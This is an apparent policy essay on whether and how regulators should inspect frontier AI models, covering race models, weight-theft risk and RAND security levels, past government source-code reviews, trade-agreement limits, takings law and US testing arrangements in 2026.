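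Suppose two teams are racing, each with a capability somewhere between 0 and 1, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A team that chose a higher level would lose too often, and one that chose a lower level would run too much risk of disaster when it won.

If each team knows its own capability and the other's, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, any safety level above 0.3 would let the other team win by taking no precautions. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information, more teams and greater enmity between teams can each increase the danger.

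In this model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that teams can be more careful when they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety when they learn they are close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities was less dangerous than each team knowing only its own, except when a small lead was very likely to decide the race.

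Today's market doesn't look like a race of that kind, since the top model changes often and several companies keep large numbers of customers. It would look more like one if developers believed that the first company to automate AI research would leave everyone else behind. In that case, an overseer could make matters worse by announcing that two unreleased models were about equally capable.

An overseer can inspect developers confidentially without revealing anything about them to their competitors, and public benchmarks already reveal a good deal about released AI models. The race models are therefore more relevant to what an overseer should publish than to whether it should inspect.

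### Why might a developer share anyway?

Governments are large customers, and an agency that wants to use a model for sensitive work may insist on examining it first. Other customers may also trust a favourable result more if it comes from an outside body that could have published a bad one.

Government testers provide skilled work that the developer would otherwise pay for. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. For a developer, finding such flaws before criminals do may be worth more than keeping its secrets from the testers.

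Companies that cooperate may also learn early how their government intends to judge them. On 1 August 2026, the White House completed its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. It previewed the framework to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations asked for the framework to be published. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories and leaves everyone else guessing at the rules.

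A developer may even want a law that requires access, because opening its code alone exposes it to a risk that its competitors avoid. Under such a law, no competitor could gain an advantage by refusing, except those beyond the law's reach. Large companies can also afford secure rooms, lawyers and staff to supervise visitors more easily than small ones. Their support for such a law could come from concern about safety, the hope of burdening smaller competitors, or both.

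## Would a regulator's access make theft by a rival state more likely?

A regulator's access would make theft more likely if the regulator received a copy of the weights, and much more likely if it guarded that copy badly. Inspecting the weights on the developer's machines would add less risk, because a thief would still have to get past the developer's defences. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not secure enough in December 2026 to keep out a determined state.

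### How could someone steal the weights?

A thief could break into the computers that hold the weights, recruit someone who works with them, tamper with a supplier's product, or get into the building. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 such methods in nine categories and reports that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

An intrusion usually takes several steps. An attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to enter the company's network, exploit a software flaw to gain wider permissions, and look for a server that can read the weights. If a less secure copy exists elsewhere, the attacker can skip most of these steps. RAND warns that such a copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

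Insiders already have some of the permissions an outside attacker needs. A foreign intelligence service might bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of its own people hired. Suppliers can unknowingly let an attacker in, for instance through software the developer builds into its own systems. Physical attacks can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device.

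The thief then has to move a very large file unnoticed. One defence is hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy, while an inspector could send out 100 megabytes of measurements in under two minutes. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, but others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

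A regulator with its own copy would have to protect its own staff, suppliers and buildings against all these methods. If its inspectors instead examined the developer's copy, the main added risk is that a foreign state could recruit them or, if they work remotely, hijack their accounts.

### What are RAND's five security levels?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including some from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SLs) based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

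| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, and monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without freely copying them |
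| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach in 2024 and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about the first two security levels but not about the highest ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

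They also disagreed about how many people should have permission to access the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. If the limit were in the low tens, even five inspectors with direct access would be a large addition. RAND notes that the number matters less when software restricts what each person can do with the weights.

### What level have developers reached?

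Most of the public information in 2025 was about what developers planned or promised. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. AI Lab Watch, a critical reviewer of developers' safety commitments, noted that these were only recommendations and that DeepMind reserved SL4 for systems that do AI research with almost no human involvement. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), DeepMind left the measures for each level unspecified because it expected them to change substantially. Anthropic said it had put in place a standard that protected its weights against "most attackers".

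On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, so they could be wrong in either direction.

Anthropic's own account supports the same conclusion, though. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), the company's August 2026 risk report acknowledged gaps in its defenses against state attackers and sophisticated insiders, and a company has little reason to invent such weaknesses. Even if a developer fully meets SL3, which covers criminals and insiders, a leading state's hackers might steal the weights from it without a regulator's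 involvement.

### How much risk does each holder add?

Suppose each organisation that holds the weights has an independent 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year. If three organisations hold them instead of one, the chance of no theft is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, so the chance of at least one theft rises from 1% to about 3%.

If one of the three is a regulator with weak security and a 20% chance of losing its copy, the chance of at least one theft rises to 21.6%, although the average risk per holder is only 7.3%. Giving a copy to a fourth organisation with a 1% risk would raise the chance of at least one theft to 22.4% but lower the average to 5.75%, so an official who looked only at the average would think security had improved.

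Most of the benefit therefore comes from improving security at the weakest holder. If the regulator halved its risk to 10%, the total risk for the three holders would fall to 11.8%. If the other two halved theirs instead, it would fall only to 20.8%.

If overseers inspect the weights on the developer's machines, the developer is still the only holder. Suppose visits by two overseers raise the developer's risk of theft from 1% to 1.4%. That is the total risk, even if one overseer has terrible security at its own office, because a hacker who broke in there would find no weights. The extra 0.4 points are a guess, and careless arrangements could add more. For instance, an overseer that connects remotely from an insecure laptop could give a hacker a route to the weights.

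States also choose their targets, so the risks aren't really independent. A state that fails to break into the developer can turn to the regulator, and would have more reason to do so as the developer's security improved. But if the holders all use the same flawed software, the same attack may succeed against several of them. The risks then overlap, so the chance of at least one theft is lower than the calculation suggests.

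How much a regulator's copy adds to the risk of theft depends on the developer's own security. If a rival state has a 30% chance of stealing the weights from the developer and a 10% chance of stealing the regulator's copy, the second copy raises the total risk from 30% to 37%. If the developer's own risk were 1%, the same copy would raise the total almost elevenfold, from 1% to 10.9%. A developer with excellent security therefore has a better argument against sharing a copy than one whose weights a rival state could already steal.

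### Have governments or developers leaked such secrets?

Governments have lost secrets they had strong reasons to protect. RAND cites breaches at the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, both of which lost hacking tools. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency.

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI hacking tool called Artex to breach several American agencies. The targets included networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denied involvement. *US agency breaches raise alarm* (Pavithran, 2026) explains that the CIA system was unclassified and that the hackers obtained no classified data from it. These cases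 show that both civilian and intelligence agencies are vulnerable, but a regulator could keep a model on a machine with no outside connection, while an email account or a crime database has to be available to many people every day.

Developers have had security failures too. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights.

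Other cases involve stolen technical information. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with economic espionage and with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. In April 2025, TIME's *Exclusive Report* described an attack that the consultancy Gladstone AI had learned of, in which someone stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. Gladstone based its account on conversations with officials and data-centre operators, and it didn't name the company or say publicly whether the stolen material included weights.

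Weights have leaked from organisations that received them legitimately. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and mentions a leak from the French company Mistral as arguably another. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither recipient was a regulator, and Meta had done little to restrict what the researchers could do with the files.

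No frontier weights are publicly known to have leaked through a regulator. This is only mildly reassuring, because regulators have rarely held such weights. Even if the risk of a leak were 26% a year, several regulators holding copies for a combined ten years would have a 5% chance of no leak. A theft might also stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

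### Does the security objection rule out all access?

The security objection is that overseers should not have access, because rival states want the weights, overseers are easier targets than developers, and nobody can undo a theft.

Rival states very probably want the weights. The distillation campaigns show how much effort Chinese companies put into copying American models' abilities. American politicians take the threat seriously. In June 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked officials to consider how the United States could protect weights from theft by China or other adversaries, according to Insurance Journal. But rival states would want the weights whether or not a regulator inspected them, so their interest doesn't count against any particular form of access.

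A small testing institute may well have weaker security than a large developer, while a weapons laboratory's classified network is probably harder to enter than the developer's. This difference matters most when the overseer takes custody of the weights, because that is the only arrangement that puts them on its own network. With on-site inspection, the remaining risk is that a foreign state could recruit an inspector or steal an inspector's login.

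The concern that access could lead to theft is still serious. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates permission to read a model's internals as a high risk for theft and ordinary queries as a medium risk. It recommends screening staff, logging sessions, making credentials expire automatically and using environments that block exports. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not regulators, and describes its ratings as only indicative. Google supported the work.

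The third premise is true of a stolen copy, and knowledge is also hard to recover, so inspection carries a risk even when no copy leaves the building. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some technical insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer can reduce this risk by showing inspectors only what they need to answer their question.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to give a copy to an overseer with poor security. It is a much weaker reason to refuse on-site inspection, because the second premise is far less convincing there and the third applies mainly to what inspectors learn. The argument also depends on the premise that the added risk of theft is worse than the dangers an inspection might uncover. This premise is harder to defend when the model might have a backdoor or could help someone build a weapon.

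### When is the objection sincere?

A developer that fears theft may also want to avoid scrutiny, and an outsider can't read its motives. Its other decisions give some evidence.

A developer that sincerely objects to access because of the risk of theft should be able to say what it would accept instead. It might invite inspectors to its offices, let them work through a secure enclave (hardware that protects data while a computer processes it), or run the inspectors' tests while they watch. The alternative has to let the regulator answer its question. If the regulator is looking for a hidden backdoor, offering it more ordinary queries to the model is close to refusing. A developer that rejects every arrangement without naming conditions it could accept probably has reasons besides the risk of theft.

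At least one government laboratory already has similar access. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a government supercomputer on a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had described the machine as a shared resource for researchers from three laboratories. Since the model runs on the laboratory's chips, some form of the weights must be on government hardware, even if OpenAI encrypts the stored copy.

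OpenAI therefore can't consistently claim that no government body could hold its weights safely. It could still refuse a civilian regulator whose computers are connected to the internet. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the announcement, so o3 was no longer its most capable model. A fair test would be whether OpenAI would give a regulator an equally old model under equally strict protection.

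If a developer lets hundreds of employees and contractors work directly with the weights, it can't easily argue that three vetted inspectors using the same restricted software would be an unacceptable risk. Its case may be stronger if only 20 people have that access, all in one guarded building.

Anthropic reasonably limits what it publishes about its security controls so that attackers can't use the information, but this also means the public can't check whether a regulator's machines would be less secure than Anthropic's. The company could show the regulator its controls in confidence and say which of them the regulator lacks. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, so he evidently doesn't think the risk of theft rules out every form of deep access.

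## What happened when governments asked for source code before?

Governments asked software companies for source code long before frontier AI. Companies that agreed usually let officials read the code under supervision but not keep a copy. This arrangement is much closer to white-box inspection of a model on the developer's machines than to a regulator holding the weights.

### Microsoft let rival states read Windows

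In January 2003 Microsoft (2003) announced its Government Security Program, which offered national governments "controlled access" to Windows source code. NATO had already signed, and so had a Russian body acting with the approval of Russia's government communications agency. On 28 February Microsoft (2003) announced that China had signed too.

Microsoft let some governments read the code of three versions of Windows through an online tool and visit its headquarters for one or two weeks, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003). Many observers thought Microsoft wanted to stop governments from switching to open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

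One signed agreement could give many organizations access to source code. In September 2003, a Chinese certification centre opened a source code review laboratory in Beijing, through which seven partners gained access. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) lists two ministry institutes and several Chinese companies among them.

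About 30 governments and organisations had joined Microsoft's source code review program by September 2004, when the company added its Office software (Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004)). Under later terms, officials have read-only access to the code through a secure website, where they can browse and search it (Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code*). The program is voluntary, so Microsoft decides which governments to admit and what they see. A government that reads the code on the website still has to trust that Microsoft built the Windows on government computers from the same code.

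### Britain examined Huawei's code for years

A centre in Banbury examined products from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for security risks under arrangements the company made with the British government in 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff were independent security experts, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre chaired a board that oversaw the work.

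The board became less confident over time. In 2016 it was satisfied that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated" (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*). Two years later it could give only "limited assurance" (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report*). It repeated that warning in 2019, after the centre had evaluated more than three dozen products. The board blamed the defects on poor "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene" (quoted in the South China Morning Post) and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019).

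The centre also studied whether it could rebuild four products from their source code. Working with Huawei's engineers, it became able to repeatedly reproduce the version of one product that customers received. Until it could do the same for the other three, reviewers couldn't be sure that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Years of access to Huawei's source code had shown Britain in detail how badly the company built its products, but the government acted mainly because new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers.

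### Conditions for selling in China and Russia

China's banking regulator issued guidance in September 2014 telling banks to use "secure and controllable" technology. More detailed rules that December required suppliers to file their source code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). China had some reason to worry about security, because Edward Snowden had disclosed about 18 months earlier that American spy agencies planted code in exported technology. Foreign governments and business groups still called the rules protectionist, as Gulf Times' *China suspends new bank tech rules after backlash* reported.

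The regulator suspended the rules in a notice dated 13 April 2015 (USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*). Foreign pressure may not have been the main reason, since Chinese banks had also objected to replacing their equipment, according to iTnews' *China suspends invasive cyber security rules*. The regulator later told Cisco, IBM and Microsoft that it planned to revive the rules (Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*). More than a dozen foreign industry groups commented on the new draft in September 2015 (SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases*).

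By then Microsoft had been letting Chinese officials read Windows code for 12 years, on terms it chose. The bank rules would have made filing the code a condition of sale.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) accepted a source code review as a condition of selling to Russia's public sector. Schectman, Volz and Stubbs (2017), in *HP Enterprise let Russia scrutinize cyberdefense system used by Pentagon*, reported for Reuters that a testing company called Echelon had reviewed the code of ArcSight, HPE's program for detecting cyberattacks, on behalf of a Russian defence agency. HPE said such reviews took place under its supervision at a centre it ran outside Russia, and that no code left the building.

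These precautions protected HPE's copy of the code, but they gave less protection to HPE's other customers, including the US military, which relied on ArcSight to alert it to attacks. A reviewer who found a flaw could remember it without reporting it. On 17 October 2017 Senator Jeanne Shaheen raised the matter with the US defence secretary (Shaheen (2017)). No attack resulting from the review has become public.

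Two other security companies decided that such reviews weren't worth the risk. According to Fortune (2017), Symantec adopted a policy in early 2016 of refusing any source-code review that a government required for market access, and McAfee followed in 2017. An AI developer that lets a foreign regulator inspect its model could face similar objections from its own government, especially if that government's armed forces use the model.

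### American trading firms kept the subpoena

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, had much the same argument with domestic firms. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, a set of rules for firms whose programs place orders without a person approving each one. Firms would have had to keep their source code in repositories open to CFTC staff without a subpoena (Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*). A subpoena is a legal demand that a company can usually challenge in court before complying.

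A trading firm's source code contains the strategy it makes money from, so a competitor could profit from reading it. The CFTC's proposal, which would have let it obtain this code without a subpoena, drew 54 comment letters, and access to source code was among the main objections (CFTC 2020). The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 but still didn't require a subpoena for access to the code.

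The CFTC's commissioners withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two. Brian Quintenz, who voted with the majority, called the planned access a "likely unconstitutional" overreach in a statement quoted by FIA, an industry trade association. The firms avoided routine inspection of their code, but the CFTC can still subpoena it in an investigation.

### What do trade agreements forbid?

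Trade agreements make a similar distinction between routine demands and investigations. After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the remaining eleven countries adopted most of its text in 2018 as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). Article 14.17 begins, "No Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, source code of software", as reproduced in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17* (2015). The article bars governments from making access a condition for selling or using software owned by a person from another member country. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, begins in nearly the same way and adds algorithms.

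| Clause | What it protects | What a regulator may still demand |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure | Changes to the code so that it complies with the law, but the article gives no express right to see it |
| USMCA Article 19.16 | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it | Source code and algorithms, for a specific inquiry and with safeguards against leaks |
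| US–Malaysia Article 3.4 (signed October 2025) | American companies' technology, production processes, source code and "other proprietary knowledge" | The same as under the USMCA, plus access to software for critical infrastructure |

The USMCA lets a regulator obtain code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. An article in Policy Options (2026) argues that this allows access only after someone has suffered harm and complained. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, says that a regulator may need to see the code before it can show grounds for an investigation.

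The wording is broader than these critics suggest. Inspections and examinations don't normally depend on suspicion. Bank examiners, for example, visit healthy banks. But the word "specific" probably rules out a standing duty on every developer to file its code before selling anything. An inspection of one named model would be easier to defend. No dispute panel seems to have settled the question.

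The agreements also leave governments other ways to get source code. The USMCA's digital chapter doesn't cover government purchasing, so an agency can insist on seeing the code of software it buys. Both agreements have exceptions for essential security interests. Neither binds the European Union, which has its own power to request code and weights.

### Are weights source code or an algorithm?

Neither the CPTPP nor the USMCA mentions weights. Source code ordinarily means instructions that people can write and read. People can't read weights as instructions, so weights aren't source code in that sense.

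Model weights come closer to meeting the USMCA's definition of an algorithm, "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". To run a model, a computer multiplies the input by one layer's weights, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. A developer could argue that the weights are part of those steps, because different weights give a different answer.

However, the article protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code". If a tax program multiplies income by a rate it looks up in a separate table, its source code expresses the multiplication but not the rate. Model weights are similarly separate from inference code, which is why the same public code can run many different models.

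A dispute panel would also consider the purpose of the clause. If that purpose is to stop governments from making companies hand over valuable technology as a condition of market entry, it applies to weights at least as strongly as to code. The better reading of the text is still that weights fall outside the clause, but a government relying on that reading would be taking some legal risk.

The technology industry has asked for a separate rule on weights. In November 2025, CCIA (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, proposed an AI annex to the USMCA that would bar the three governments from requiring companies to disclose weights as a condition for marketing an AI application. The request suggests that the industry doubts the existing clause covers weights, although it may just want certainty.

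As worded, the proposal would stop a government from making access to the weights a condition of sale. It would not ban requirements for documentation or tests that leave the weights undisclosed, but it lacks an explicit exception for investigations that need the weights. Opponents have described the proposal as broader than it is. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky (2026) wrote in July that lobbyists wanted to bar governments from requesting information about how weights operate. Policy Options argued that the annex would prevent Canada from adopting measures like the EU's documentation duties or Britain's testing before release.

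### Newer agreements and the USMCA review

The ban in the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) probably covers weights, since they easily count as "proprietary knowledge". The exception for investigations is narrower and mentions only source code and algorithms. A Malaysian regulator therefore has clear permission to examine a developer's code, but not its weights. The regulator could argue that a demand made during an investigation isn't a condition for doing business, so the ban doesn't apply.

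The ban restricts only Malaysia. Bangladesh made a similar promise on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technology transfer prohibition in United States-Bangladesh Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) counts both agreements among ten of this kind that the United States had concluded by August 2026, and suggests using their digital rules as a template. Signing does not bring the rules into effect; the Malaysian agreement normally starts 60 days after both governments confirm they have completed their legal procedures.

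On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA for another 16 years, so the three countries must now review it annually. It remains in force and will expire in 2036 unless they agree to extend it (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*, 2026).

As of 18 October 2026, the ban on demanding weights was only a lobbying proposal in North America. The digital chapter had not changed, and ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) had found no government proposal on weights. Canada had suspended its talks with the United States in August, and the next round between the United States and Mexico had no date.

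### When does disclosure become a taking?

In the United States, the Constitution also limits what the government can do with trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get permission to sell its pesticides. The agency could publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

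The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so publishing it could be a taking. From 1978, the law specified how the agency would use and disclose companies' data, so a company that still applied had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

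*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) concerned a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand. The state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. The federal appeals court in Boston ruled against the law. According to its lead opinion, publication would destroy the value of the secret recipes, and letting the companies keep selling cigarettes was not enough in return.

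Publication matters in these cases because it destroys a trade secret, while confidential disclosure to a regulator normally doesn't. A law requiring confidential inspection of weights would therefore probably survive a takings challenge, especially if it set out the terms in advance. If a law required the government to publish a leading model's weights, the government might owe the developer billions of dollars.

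Some cases between these two are harder. For example, a regulator might keep a copy of a model and let another agency run it without paying the developer, which neither court had to consider. Courts would also have to decide whether permission to sell an AI model is a benefit from the government, like a pesticide registration, or an ordinary business activity, like selling cigarettes. Developers could also use the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, to challenge demands made without a subpoena.

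### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The earlier disputes are a good guide to inspection on the developer's premises. Microsoft and HPE let foreign governments read their code without handing over a copy, and an AI developer could set similar limits. The British centre had difficulty matching source code to finished products, and an AI overseer likewise has to confirm that customers are using the model it inspected. This should be easier with weights, since the overseer can compare fingerprints of two files without rebuilding anything.

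The comparison is much weaker for custody. An official who reads part of the Windows source code on a website doesn't get a working operating system. Building one would require nearly all the code and the right tools, and the official would then have to maintain it without Microsoft's updates. A copy of a model's weights is nearly a finished product, and the developer can't repair or recall it, whereas Microsoft can fix a flaw that a reviewer finds in Windows.

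Inspecting weights also takes more equipment than inspecting source code. A skilled programmer can learn a lot by reading code, but an inspector has to run a model to learn much from its weights, so the developer must supply accelerators as well as a secure room. Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. They have to examine equipment without learning its secrets, and they use "managed access" to limit what they see.

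A developer's training code is more like the trading firms' programs than like Windows, because a few pages may be enough to reveal a valuable method.

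## What does the United States government get to see?

The United States government can test several leading developers' models before public release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. No public document shows that any developer has given the government weights or source code to inspect. Outsiders know less about the government's testing than they did a year ago, because the rules for its newest review process are secret and its main civilian testing body has stopped publishing results.

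### The testing agreements

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department institute that includes CAISI. The companies promised "access to major new models" before and after public release, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't provide for making the test results public.

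Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. They will reportedly give it model versions with reduced or disabled safeguards so that it can look for capabilities relevant to national security (Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access*). A company can supply such a version through an API and keep the weights on its own servers.

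In June the New York Times reported that Meta was the only major developer that hadn't voluntarily shared its models. Officials had been emailing the company to ask for them. A Meta spokesperson said the company hoped "to sign the agreement soon", according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. Meta has since attended a White House briefing on model reviews and signed a safety pledge, but neither commits it to testing by CAISI.

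The public wording of the agreements doesn't show that companies give the government copies of their models, although news reports often describe companies as "submitting" or "turning in" their models. The full contracts are private, so it remains possible that they do. The clearest known case of a leading developer's weights on government hardware is still OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, which OpenAI put there for scientists to use.

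### What did Executive Order 14409 set up?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a review process for models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The agencies had to develop classified benchmarks of these abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, helped design the process only as a consultant, and the order doesn't require the NSA director to consult it about individual models. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was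 excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

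Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though several news reports describe them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government's access could start on 2 August.

The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limit on use matters to developers because an agency that receives a model for testing may want to keep it for its own operations. But the order doesn't define "appropriate", and section 5 states that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. A developer that wants enforceable protection needs a contract or must rely on other laws.

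Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing models. This stops agencies from citing the order to block a release, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

The order refers throughout to "access" and never mentions weights or source code. Either an account on the developer's servers or a copy on a classified machine would satisfy it. The Congressional Research Service expects that developers who take part may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of simulated attacks. It also warns that hackers may target federal systems that collect such details from several companies.

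On 5 June Trump issued a separate memorandum telling security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA therefore has reason both to inspect new models and to want them for its own work.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline passed on 1 August without an announcement. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reported. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that the administration wouldn't publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was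 still unpublished, and it seems not to have been published since.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. It exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios learned more from three people connected to the order. According to a summary of the Axios report by the conservative outlet The Blaze, *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), models under review are kept in "secure environments", several officials have access to them, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of them for 30 days.

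"Secure environments" could mean the developer's protected servers or government machines. If it means government machines, the government has custody of the weights during each review, and the risk of theft depends partly on the government's security. Developers that attended the briefing presumably know which meaning is correct.

The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, although The Blaze describes the whole framework as classified. Officials may therefore be able to publish the rest.

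The secrecy could weaken the framework. People in the industry warned Semafor that companies absent from the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argued that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. He wanted a predictable process backed by Congress's authority.

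The release of GPT-5.6 shows how such a review can work. OpenAI had planned to launch the model to everyone, but at the government's request it released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and "the models' capabilities" beforehand, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That could mean anything from a slide presentation to weeks of testing. OpenAI was delayed by 12 days, and the public still doesn't know what officials examined or why they were satisfied.

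### What has changed since September?

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The one-page accord is voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

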